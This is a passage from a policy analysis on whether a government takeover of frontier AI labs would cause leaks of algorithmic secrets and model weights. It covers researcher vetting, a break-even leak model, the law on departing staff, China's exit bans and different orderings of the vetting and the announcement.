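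The labs can apply these measures to non-citizens and start them on an employee's first day, which are both advantages over a clearance. But unlike official investigators, a private company cannot search the government's intelligence files, so it may not know that a new hire's former colleague works for a foreign service. It also has commercial reasons to be lenient with a star researcher, although Groves's treatment of Oppenheimer suggests that governments do this too.

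The Alfozan case is mixed evidence about how well the labs' security works. OpenAI found the recorder behind the television within about two days, examined the camera footage and soon had a suspect. But if prosecutors are right about the dozens of recordings, he had captured many meetings before the discovery.

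## Could a takeover cause the leaks it is meant to prevent?

A takeover could increase leaks of algorithmic secrets if it drove out several hundred people who knew them and even a few percent of those people then shared them with a rival. It would be less likely to increase theft of model weights, because nobody can memorize the weights and few people need to handle them.

### The argument in parts

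The argument that a takeover would backfire has four premises:

1. A takeover shuts out or alienates people who already know the lab's secrets.
2. Some of these people then join or inform rivals.
3. Some of the people who stay, or who replace them, have access before officials finish checking them.
4. The government is most likely to act when the secrets are most valuable.

If all four are true, a takeover causes some leaks at a very bad time. Whether total leakage rises depends on how many other leaks the new security prevents.

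The parts of this argument come from different authors, who mostly use them for other purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the clearest case for the first premise. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. The paper says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. Removing them all would "drive this talent abroad and undermine U.S. competitiveness." The paper warns about losing skilled people but does not predict that they would leak secrets. It does describe a leak by a current employee, who visits an adversary country where officials demand research ideas before letting the researcher leave.

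Harris and Harris quote a senior researcher at a leading lab who said that "well over 50%" of the lab's researchers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. They consider foreign staff both necessary and dangerous. According to intelligence professionals they interviewed, China pressures people, including some US citizens, by first limiting their relatives' health care or careers and eventually imprisoning the relatives. Harris and Harris concede that a project would face hard choices about researchers who fail the vetting. They mention executive powers that could help but redact the details.

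*Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), a statement to the US-China commission, supports the second premise. Lohn said that China had tempted AI researchers with money through its Thousand Talents Program and coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring fugitives home. He added that US policies that repelled foreign talent had helped this effort.

Aschenbrenner contributed to the second and fourth premises. He warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who had the secrets in their head. He also expected the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, perhaps only on the verge of superintelligence. He thought this would slow research far more than gradual tightening, so he concluded that the labs should start tightening security earlier. He still wanted a government project. The third premise describes the Manhattan Project, where Groves let people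 start work before investigators had finished checking them.

### How the secrets could get out

A researcher can leak algorithmic secrets from memory. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights would each let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Ronald Pelton leaked secrets from memory during the Cold War. He left the National Security Agency in 1979 with money troubles and no documents. The next year he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and he later described an American operation to tap a Soviet undersea cable. The Soviets paid him about $35,000. Model weights are too large to memorize, since a model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter.

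A researcher who wanted to take the weights, or any code or experiment logs too long to remember, would have to copy them. Staff would probably hear about a takeover weeks in advance, because the lab would have to negotiate a contract and collect clearance forms. Anyone who expected to lose access could use that time to copy files. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program found that many employees who stole intellectual property took it within about a month of leaving. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files before he left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft.

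Most staff should not be able to copy weights. But a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let an employee reach the company's most valuable weights and remove them undetected. He said the company had left both flaws open for months. Labs have tightened their security since then.

A foreign intelligence service could also recruit people whom the takeover had angered. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, whom it had trained for a post in Moscow, after polygraph tests raised questions about drug use and theft. Howard sold the KGB what he knew and fled to the Soviet Union in 1985. He had learned the CIA's secrets before it decided that he was unreliable, and a takeover would put many researchers in the same position at once. Someone who had left the project could betray mainly algorithmic secrets. A resentful employee still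 on the project, perhaps one whose spouse had lost a job there, might also be able to get access to the weights.

The vetting gap adds less danger than it seems to, because researchers who keep working on interim clearances had the same access before the takeover. The added risk comes mostly from replacements hired in a hurry and from merging labs. If three labs pooled their research, a spy in one could learn the methods of all three, and perhaps access their weights, unless managers kept the teams apart.

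The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, suggest that a quick background check can miss foreign contacts. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). If so, the contact probably began before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. A search of criminal and credit records would not have found it, but a full investigation might have. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights or source code (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). A hidden recorder captures only what people say, so it mainly puts methods and plans at risk.

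### A simple model

In the earlier example of a 1,000-person team, about 270 people leave the lab if half of those excluded accept unclassified jobs. If the number is 300 and each person who leaves has a 1% chance of informing a rival because of the takeover, there will be 3 informants on average. With a 10% chance, there will be 30 on average.

The full calculation is

extra leaks = *N* × *p* × *s* + *G* − *P*

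where

- *N* is the number of people who leave
- *p* is the chance that a leaver informs a rival who would not have done so otherwise
- *s* is the share of the leaver's knowledge that is still useful by then
- *G* is the number of extra leaks during the vetting gap
- *P* is the number of leaks that vetting and isolation prevent

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off. Suppose that without a takeover the lab would have 10 leaks over the next few years, where one leak means one informant with completely up-to-date knowledge. The new security would prevent 7 of them, hasty hiring would add 1, and half of what the leavers know would still be useful. If each leaver has a 1% chance of informing, the leavers add 1.5 leaks, and the takeover reduces the total by 4.5. If the chance is 10%, they add 15, and the takeover raises the total by 9.

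The takeover breaks even when

*p* = (*P* − *G*) / (*N* × *s*) = 6 / 150 = 4%

The next table gives the break-even chance for other values, still with 300 leavers. If the true chance is higher than the figure in the table, the takeover causes more leaks than it prevents.

| Leaks prevented, minus those in the vetting gap | All knowledge still useful | Half still useful | A quarter still useful |
|---|---|---|---|
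| 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 15 | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Counting informants can exaggerate the damage, because ten people who know the same method can give it away only once. A more useful measure is the chance that at least one person reveals a given method. If all 300 leavers know the method and each has a 1% chance of informing a rival, the chance that it leaks is 95%. If only 30 people at the lab know it and 9 of them leave, the chance is 9%, or 61% if each leaver's chance of informing is 10%. A takeover that drives people out is therefore much less likely to leak a given method if the lab has already limited it to those who need it.

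The result is different for weights. If 20 of the 300 leavers could copy them and each had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be 0.2 thefts on average. A project could also keep the weights on computers with no connection to outside networks and ban phones and USB drives from the building, as secure government sites do according to AI Frontiers. Those measures protect weights better than ideas, because they stop files from leaving but not a researcher who remembers a method. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights from even the best-defended private lab if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

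Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more pessimistic about how much security the government could add. They think it is implausible to keep AI secrets from a superpower, and that trying would take years and drive away much of the country's foreign talent. The government's record is mixed. According to The Washington Times, China spied on the Energy Department's weapons laboratories on a large scale in the 1990s and obtained secrets about every nuclear weapon then deployed. In a more cautious 1999 assessment, the intelligence agencies could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA documents in 2013. Afterwards the agency began monitoring its staff much more closely for unusual behavior, as Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers. An estimate that assumes government security would prevent every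 leak is far too generous.

### If the labs already leak heavily

Driving out people who know a lab's secrets does little harm if China already has those secrets. Harris and Harris advise assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the US labs have. One researcher told them of a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything the lab did. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading all the labs' research and code every night.

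These are opinions, some of them from well-placed people, and the public evidence shows much less. Linwei Ding took files from Google. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026. These cases show that labs lose secrets, but not that China receives everything. Chinese models still trail American ones, which suggests that it doesn't, though a shortage of chips could explain some of the gap. DeepSeek also developed much of its own technology. Harris and Harris estimate that three techniques in its V3 model made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published all three.

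The more the labs already leak, the stronger the case for a takeover, because the researchers it excluded would have less new to tell a rival and better security would prevent more future leaks. Someone who argues that the labs are full of spies therefore can't also claim that excluded researchers would give China something new, except for secrets so recent that the spies haven't yet passed them on.

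### Where the leavers would go

Most leavers would probably stay in the United States or move to an allied country. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, only 10 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers went to China in six years. If 120 of the 300 leavers are from China and 10% of them go back, that is 12 people, or 4% of all leavers, which equals the break-even chance in the example above. This counts everyone who returns as an informant, because a researcher at a Chinese lab would probably use what they knew even without meaning to betray anyone.

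When researchers leave matters as much as how many leave. If the 12 left evenly over six years, and the value of their knowledge halved every eight months, they would do as much damage as about 2 informants who left on the first day. That is well below the 6 leaks that would cancel out the takeover's benefit in the example. If exclusion tripled the number who returned, and all 36 left within a year, they would do as much damage as about 22 who left on the first day.

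A higher rate is believable. The researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study could still do AI research in America, but if the government took over every frontier lab, excluded researchers could not train frontier models there. Sheehan and Zhuang note that such work was scarce in China five or ten years ago, and that Chinese companies and universities have since caught up quickly. But many of these researchers have children in American schools, a house or a pending green card, and they could find other well-paid work nearby.

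A rival can also benefit when a researcher leaves for a third country. Erdal Arıkan, who trained in the United States, returned to Turkey and invented a method of correcting errors in wireless signals. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Huawei approached him, quickly absorbed his work and became the leading supplier of wireless technology. Arıkan had published the method, so his case shows that a country that loses a scientist can also lose that scientist's future inventions, even if the scientist never reveals a secret.

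### How fast AI secrets lose value

Some important methods have stayed secret for only a few months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and described its training.

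Broader estimates also suggest that methods age quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Aschenbrenner used a similar rate, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. If a secret's value also halved every eight months, a departing employee's knowledge would keep about 59% of its value after six months, 35% after a year and 13% after two. But the rate measures progress across the whole field, so it is only a rough guide to how long any one secret stays valuable.

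Older research on other industries gives similar timescales. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

The decline could be even faster now. If Chinese labs are only 90 days behind and keep up the same pace, they should match what a departing researcher last saw at the American lab within about three months, without help. They may get there by a different route, though, so an American method could still save them money afterwards. Knowledge of failures also tends to stay useful longer than knowledge of the latest model. A researcher who remembers that a lab spent six months and $200 million on an approach that never worked could help a rival avoid the same mistake a year later.

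The best reply is that most secrets soon lose their value, but it is weakest at the moment described in the fourth premise. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of weights for an AI system that can do AI research by itself, just before such systems begin to improve one another rapidly. With those weights, China could start the same process almost immediately. Even a secret that would be worthless in six months might then be decisive, because six months could be long enough to settle the race.

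### Legal limits on people who leave

American law is least able to restrain the departing staff who are most likely to help China, because most of its restrictions can be enforced only against people who signed an agreement or who stay within reach of American courts.

The secrecy agreement that comes with a clearance lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that a former CIA officer had published without the review he had agreed to. But a Chinese researcher whom the project excludes on the first day would never have signed a government secrecy agreement, only the lab's confidentiality agreement. Espionage law also covers people who signed nothing, if they knowingly give national-defense information to someone not entitled to it. Courts have rarely had to decide whether that law applies to a method that a person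 helped invent at a private company before the government classified it.

**Trade-secret law** covers secrets a person remembers as well as files. Stealing them to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and other trade-secret theft up to 10. But the theft is hard to prove. Even the files Ding uploaded were not enough to sustain the espionage counts against him, and a ten-minute conversation leaves much less evidence. Courts also let workers take their general skills to a new job, and the boundary between a skill and a secret is hard to draw in machine learning. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars federal judges from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

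California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most **non-compete clauses**, which stop people from working for a competitor. In 2024 the state extended the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a government buying a lab might try to include such terms when it bought researchers' shares. A judge could well reject that for an ordinary engineer with a small stake. Congress could override the California rule for AI researchers, but a non-compete clause would still be hard to enforce against someone who had moved to Beijing.

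Trading firms manage to keep their secrets, even though people in the business told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's edge. One reason is that they rely heavily on paying departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, which they can do in New York and London, where many of them are based. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was doing the same with some staff in Britain, for up to a year.

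In California, paid leave keeps researchers from joining a rival only as long as they choose to accept the money. A year's leave for 300 people at $2 million each would cost $600 million, and by the eight-month estimate their knowledge would lose about two-thirds of its value in that time. The leave would appeal most to people who had no plans to help a rival, while someone with a $100 million offer from a Chinese lab could refuse it.

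Money can also give an employee who is a security risk a reason to stay. Alfozan, for example, was allegedly waiting for his stock to vest. According to ABC News, prosecutors say they found a note called "Riyadh tasks" that listed jobs such as finding an apartment and was last edited about two weeks before he allegedly planted the recorder.

**Travel limits** would be the harshest option. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Most of the excluded researchers would have foreign passports, which the United States cannot revoke, but federal rules let officials stop a non-citizen from leaving if they believe the person has national-defense information and is likely to disclose it. The person can ask for a hearing. The government used a similar power to keep Qian Xuesen in the country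 for five years before it let him go to China. To use this power on excluded researchers, the government would also have to let them stay after they lost their work visas.

Two newer laws restrict the work itself. Since 2022, former intelligence employees who held certain posts may never work for the governments of China, Russia and a few other countries, and must wait 30 months before working for any other foreign government. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans, including green-card holders, to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China, and some soon quit their jobs at Chinese companies. A similar rule for AI could deter citizens and permanent residents who want to keep living in the United States. It would have little effect on a Chinese engineer who had gone home for good, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

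### China's limits on its own researchers

China restricts its leading AI researchers more directly. Some companies collect researchers' passports, saying that the work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web, relaying Bloomberg, called this an informal exit ban without court review, and noted that the authorities present it sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The practice began with DeepSeek staff and would be much harder to enforce if it were extended to several thousand researchers at other companies.

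The limits now also cover some families. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed Beijing's permission even for short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Formal border rules took effect the same month. Officials can stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers China's industrial or technological security, according to the Associated Press report *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026). If someone has committed a crime abroad that endangers national security, officials can also hold that person for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travelers.

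China's power to stop researchers from leaving the country could make leaks of American secrets either less or more likely. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco may hesitate to join a lab in Beijing if she might never be allowed to leave. But if she keeps her American job and flies home to see her parents, officials could accuse her of harming China's security through her work and keep her there. That would give them a legal way to apply the pressure that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

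The United States could not easily copy China's approach. Courts would review the cases, and the people kept in the country would include foreigners whom the government had just barred from their own research, whereas China's limits apply mostly to people who still work in its AI industry. Bloomberg concluded that China's policy might push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before the restrictions applied to them. Foreign researchers who expected an American exit ban might likewise leave before the takeover, while all their knowledge was still current.

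## How could a government order the steps to lose fewer people and secrets?

A government could lose fewer people and secrets by carefully choosing whom to admit to the project and the order in which it vets people, restricts their access and tells them about the takeover. The four main policies on admission are to accept only citizens, to vet people according to what they can access, to help foreign staff stay, and to leave the labs private and have officials help with the vetting. The last three are compatible, and several of their supporters want more than one.

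### Admitting only citizens

Supporters of a citizens-only rule argue that it is quick to apply and does not require investigators to guess how someone will behave. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten Republican colleagues made a similar case about Chinese nationals in a January 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. According to The Washington Times, they argued that vetting could not reveal which scientists had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members. They added that even scientists without such ties "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime" to hand over what they had learned.

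If the senators are right about coercion, better background checks would not solve the problem, because a researcher could pass honestly and come under pressure later. But the letter also describes Chinese nationals as people who "will turn everything they know over" to the party, and it doesn't follow that all of them will be coerced just because many could be.

The senators wanted the Energy Department's laboratories to exclude Chinese nationals, a narrower rule than citizens-only because it would still admit Canadians and Indians. If a team of 1,000 had 400 non-citizens, including 150 Chinese nationals, the senators' rule would remove the 150 and a citizens-only rule would remove all 400. Both rules would admit a naturalized American whose parents live in Shanghai, although Chinese officials could threaten her parents just as they could threaten a Chinese national's.

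A private lab could not adopt a citizens-only rule on its own. Federal law bars employers from rejecting refugees and many green-card holders for not being citizens, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. A classified contract would meet that condition.

The rule protects secrets best when a lab applies it to new hires, who don't know any secrets yet, as Los Alamos could have done in 1943. In an existing AI lab, it would remove people who already know the methods.

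### Vetting by access

The graded screening that Khawam and Schnabel propose follows the way the government already grades its own jobs, by how much harm a person's access could do. It has three levels:

| Access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and a search of government lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking abilities | A deeper review of contacts with foreign countries |
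| Moving raw model weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review based on the clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

The contacts review comes from the rules on arms exports. Under one of those rules, the employer checks whether a person has regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, or other signs that the person might pass technology on. Nationality alone does not bar the person from seeing controlled material. Nearly every researcher with parents in China would have some contact to report, so reviewers would still have to judge which contacts mattered.

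The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force has proposed a standard that also grades vetting, monitoring and access, according to Khawam and Schnabel. SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels for AI systems, means protection against the most capable governments. The task force has about 40 members from across the industry. One of its leaders said in a May talk, *Security* (2025), that it wanted to make SL5 possible for US labs within three years.

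Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a two-to-three-year government program with the same goal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and DCSA, the Pentagon's background-check agency, would design screening for AI staff who can reach sensitive systems. The program would develop security tools before anyone needed all of them, so labs could tighten security quickly if a model became strategically important. Nevo does not set out numbered levels of vetting.

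Nevo would also restrict what vetted insiders can do. Staff would reach the weights only through interfaces that limit how much data can leave, and would do the most sensitive work on isolated networks. If an interface released at most one gigabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model through it would take almost three years. Staff would also have a clear way to tell the government about threats, and people who could undermine a system's security on their own might get special protection. Without these measures, an engineer whose parents were under pressure might feel she had to comply or face the threat alone.

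Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for changing employment law to allow such checks. Under its rules, the private companies that run nuclear power plants must check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort. They also arrange a psychological assessment and watch for worrying behavior afterwards. Foreigners can qualify, so the United States already has strict vetting for private staff without requiring citizenship.

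Matching the depth of each check to a person's access saves investigators a lot of time. A vetting office that can complete ten in-depth reviews a week would need three weeks to review the 30 people who can move model weights, but almost two years to review a staff of 1,000.

Algorithmic secrets fit this approach less well. A researcher who invents a cheaper training method may never need to copy weights or disable safeguards, so she could get only the middle check under Khawam and Schnabel's levels. Nevo includes algorithmic insights among the assets labs should protect. But if everyone who knew an important method needed the strictest vetting, the top level could grow to include most of the research staff. RAND researchers who studied security rules in seven areas of American industry warned that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small companies and weaken US competitiveness.

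### Keeping foreign staff

Some supporters of foreign recruitment see it as part of beating China rather than a concession that weakens security. IFP (2025), advising the government on its AI Action Plan, made attracting and retaining "superstar AI talent" one of six priorities, alongside better export controls. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended recruiting leading AI researchers worldwide and working with companies to improve security at their labs. Both were advising on national AI policy, not a takeover, but the same reasoning suggests a project should try to keep the foreign researchers it already depends on.

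The government would have to start speeding up citizenship well before the takeover. Suppose Congress raised the limit on fast-track naturalizations from five a year to 500 and waived most of the residence period. If naturalization took eight months and a Top Secret clearance took the contractor average of 243 days, a researcher who already had a green card would wait about 16 months. Researchers on work visas would wait longer, because they would need green cards first.

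Retention pay could keep people at the company in the meantime. Paying 400 non-citizens an extra $1 million a year for 16 months would cost about $530 million, or roughly 0.05% of Anthropic's valuation in mid-2026. The company could hold back most of the money until the end, so that people who left early would lose it. But pay would not make up for losing interesting work, and someone who came to train frontier models might prefer a lower salary at a chipmaker to 16 months of cleaning public data.

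A project could also offer places to citizens of allied countries, perhaps at a second classified site in London. Britain would vet its own citizens and give the United States assurances about them, as it did for the British Mission during the war. British researchers could then keep doing secret work without becoming US citizens, but this would not help most Indian and Chinese researchers. The United States would also have to share the methods with the British government and rely on British vetting, which failed to identify Klaus Fuchs as a spy.

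Cotton and his colleagues would probably object that US citizenship does not protect a researcher's parents from Chinese officials. But adjudicators would still consider the parents before granting a clearance. The disagreement is about whether officials can judge that risk well enough person by person, or should assume it is too high for everyone from China.

### Government help for private labs

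The Trump administration adopted a version of assisted vetting in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint tests of AI systems, security research, better protection for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting". Officials could therefore carry out the instruction without vetting anyone. The memorandum does not specify which employees they would check, whether foreign staff could take part or who would see the results.

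The law firm Crowell & Moring confirms in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the partnerships are voluntary. The memorandum also orders officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts for national-security problems, and the firm asks whether joining the reserve might become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The reserve resembles the corps that the Institute for Law & AI had proposed seven months earlier, but the memorandum does not provide for clearing the reserve's members in advance, which was a central part of the institute's proposal.

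The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Four days earlier, the White House had announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Supporters of assisted vetting can argue that it adds the government's intelligence to a lab's own checks without forcing anyone out. The labs have recently hired former intelligence officers, which suggests they want this kind of expertise. The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state-backed theft of technology, said spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, according to Constantin.

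#### California's law on background reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act lets employees learn what an outside firm's background inquiry covers and see a copy of the report. It also requires the lab to get the employee's written permission.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a company cannot safely give a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

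The law's disclosure rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so they mainly affect routine screening. They also apply to reports from outside firms, so a lab's own security team has more freedom, though it must still normally give employees copies of certain public records it collects about them, such as arrests and lawsuits.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials could keep the sensitive findings and give labs only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for certain sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for all other jobs.

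Secret recommendations could be unfair to employees. When the government refuses someone a clearance, it normally gives reasons and a chance to respond. But an engineer at a private lab who was the subject of a secret recommendation might learn only that she could no longer use the lab's newest model. If the government had confused her with someone else, she and her employer might be unable to correct the mistake. Giving her the right to have an independent official review her file would reduce this risk without showing her the file.

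#### Voluntary or required

A voluntary program also lets the least careful lab decline. Nevo argues that companies have too little reason to protect themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind if they alone spend heavily on security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national-security responsibility, not a private business decision. That principle is hard to reconcile with a voluntary program. The government could make vetting a condition of federal contracts, but a lab that earned most of its money from other customers might still refuse.

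### Locking people out first

Suppose the government decides to take over a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 were born in the United States, 200 are naturalized citizens and 400 are non-citizens. The fastest plan is to announce the takeover, classify the newest methods and models, lock out everyone without a clearance, and start vetting.

| Time | Who can use the newest work | What excluded staff could leak |
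|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The few people who already have clearances | Everything they remember, all of it current |
| Month 1 | Up to 400 US-born staff with interim clearances | Nearly the same |
| Month 9 | Also most of the naturalized staff | Knowledge worth a little under half its original value |
| Month 12 | Almost every citizen who has passed and stayed | Knowledge worth about a third of its original value |

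The last column assumes that the value of a secret halves every eight months, that the lock-out works, and that nobody copied files beforehand.

The advantage of this plan is speed. If officials learned that a foreign service was about to steal a model, they could not spend nine months clearing a team first. A real surprise would also give nobody time to copy files. But surprise is difficult when the government needs a contract with the company. If a rumor spread three weeks ahead, 400 foreign researchers would have a reason to leave while they still had full access.

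Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic is a small example of locking people out first. The company had to cut off its foreign staff before anyone had settled how they might qualify to return. The order also could not remove what those employees already knew about how Anthropic had built its models. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish rules in advance, so that labs do not have to infer them from orders to individual companies.

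Some citizens would probably leave a locked-out lab early too, because their colleagues would be gone and most citizens would have no classified work for the first few weeks. Rivals could call all 1,000 researchers on the day of the announcement, when the project could promise very few of them a return date.

### Vetting first and announcing last

A slower plan would first clear 200 citizens, then move the most sensitive work to them, and announce the takeover six months later. To end up with 200, the lab might have to submit about 230 people for vetting, since some would fail or withdraw.

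| Time | Who can use the newest work | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 8 | Everyone who had access before | Anything that could leak before, as well as the plan |
| Month 9 | The core team of 200, while the other 800 work on existing models and products | New methods, but only through the core team, and older ones through anyone |
| Month 15, announcement | The core team, joined within weeks by citizens with interim clearances | Excluded staff's knowledge, by now at least six months old |

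If the eight-month estimate is right, the excluded researchers' knowledge would have lost about 40% of its value by the time of the announcement. The project would also already have a working team that day, so its research could continue.

The disadvantage of vetting first is that the lab spends the first eight months with roughly its old security. The earlier leakage example, in which new security prevents 7 leaks, allows a rough comparison. If those leaks would have occurred evenly over three years, a nine-month delay lets through 1.75 of them. With 300 leavers and a 1% chance that each informs a rival, locking people out first leads to 3 leaks and vetting first leads to about 3.5. With a 4% chance, locking people out first leads to 12 leaks and vetting first to about 9. Vetting first leads to fewer leaks if the chance is above about 1.4%.

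The lab could improve these results by limiting access before it starts vetting. It can put weights behind a restricted interface and stop sharing every new method with the whole staff without clearing anyone first. If such limits prevented half of the leaks during the nine months, vetting first would do better whenever the chance was above about 0.7%. The limits would also apply equally to Americans and foreigners, so staff could infer less from them about a coming citizenship rule.

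### Whether the vetting can stay quiet

The government cannot investigate people for clearances without their knowledge, because each applicant has to fill in a long form and sign releases that let investigators collect records. Some researchers would refuse, and others would ask why they suddenly needed a Top Secret clearance when they had never done government work.

The rest of the lab would notice too. If investigators spoke to five people about each of 230 applicants, they would hold about 1,150 interviews, many of them with colleagues. Applicants would also have to list close foreign friends, some of whom might work in the same lab. Foreign researchers could soon work out that only Americans were getting the forms.

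If the plan became known early, the result could be worse than an immediate lock-out. If a newspaper revealed it in month 3, the 400 non-citizens would learn that they were likely to lose their work but would keep their access for at least six more months. They could look for jobs abroad, and foreign intelligence services would know which lab to approach. The government could then lock everyone out early, but it would have few cleared staff and would have gained little by waiting.

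The lab would also need an honest reason to sponsor the applicants, since the industrial rules forbid clearing people just to build a reserve. Nevo's proposal could provide one, as it calls for faster clearances for key industry staff so that intelligence agencies can warn them about threats to AI systems. A lab could openly clear 200 people for a contract that includes such briefings, and those people could later form the core team. But if the briefings were only a pretext, employees might feel deceived when the takeover came, and some of those with clearances could resign.

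Officials could tell staff more without giving them a date. For example, the lab might announce that it was expanding its classified work, and offer foreign researchers retention pay, help with citizenship and a guaranteed period of unclassified work. This warning would cause some people to leave early, but before the project developed its most valuable methods. It might persuade others to stay, because they would know what to expect for their jobs. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

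Officials might refuse 15 of the 230 applicants during early vetting, and those 15 would return to their desks knowing that the government did not trust them. The lab could move them away from the weights, but they would still remember the methods, as Edward Lee Howard did after the CIA fired him as a trainee. Announcing the takeover immediately would not prevent these refusals, but the people refused would already have lost access when they found out.

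Finally, the core team would need a secure place to work. Nevo wrote that no existing facility can both fully use frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable governments. A full-scale secure data center would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo suggested starting with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not pretrain new ones. These sites could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. With only a pilot site, the project could protect its finished weights by month 9, but the 200 cleared researchers would still have to train the next model in a less secure data center.
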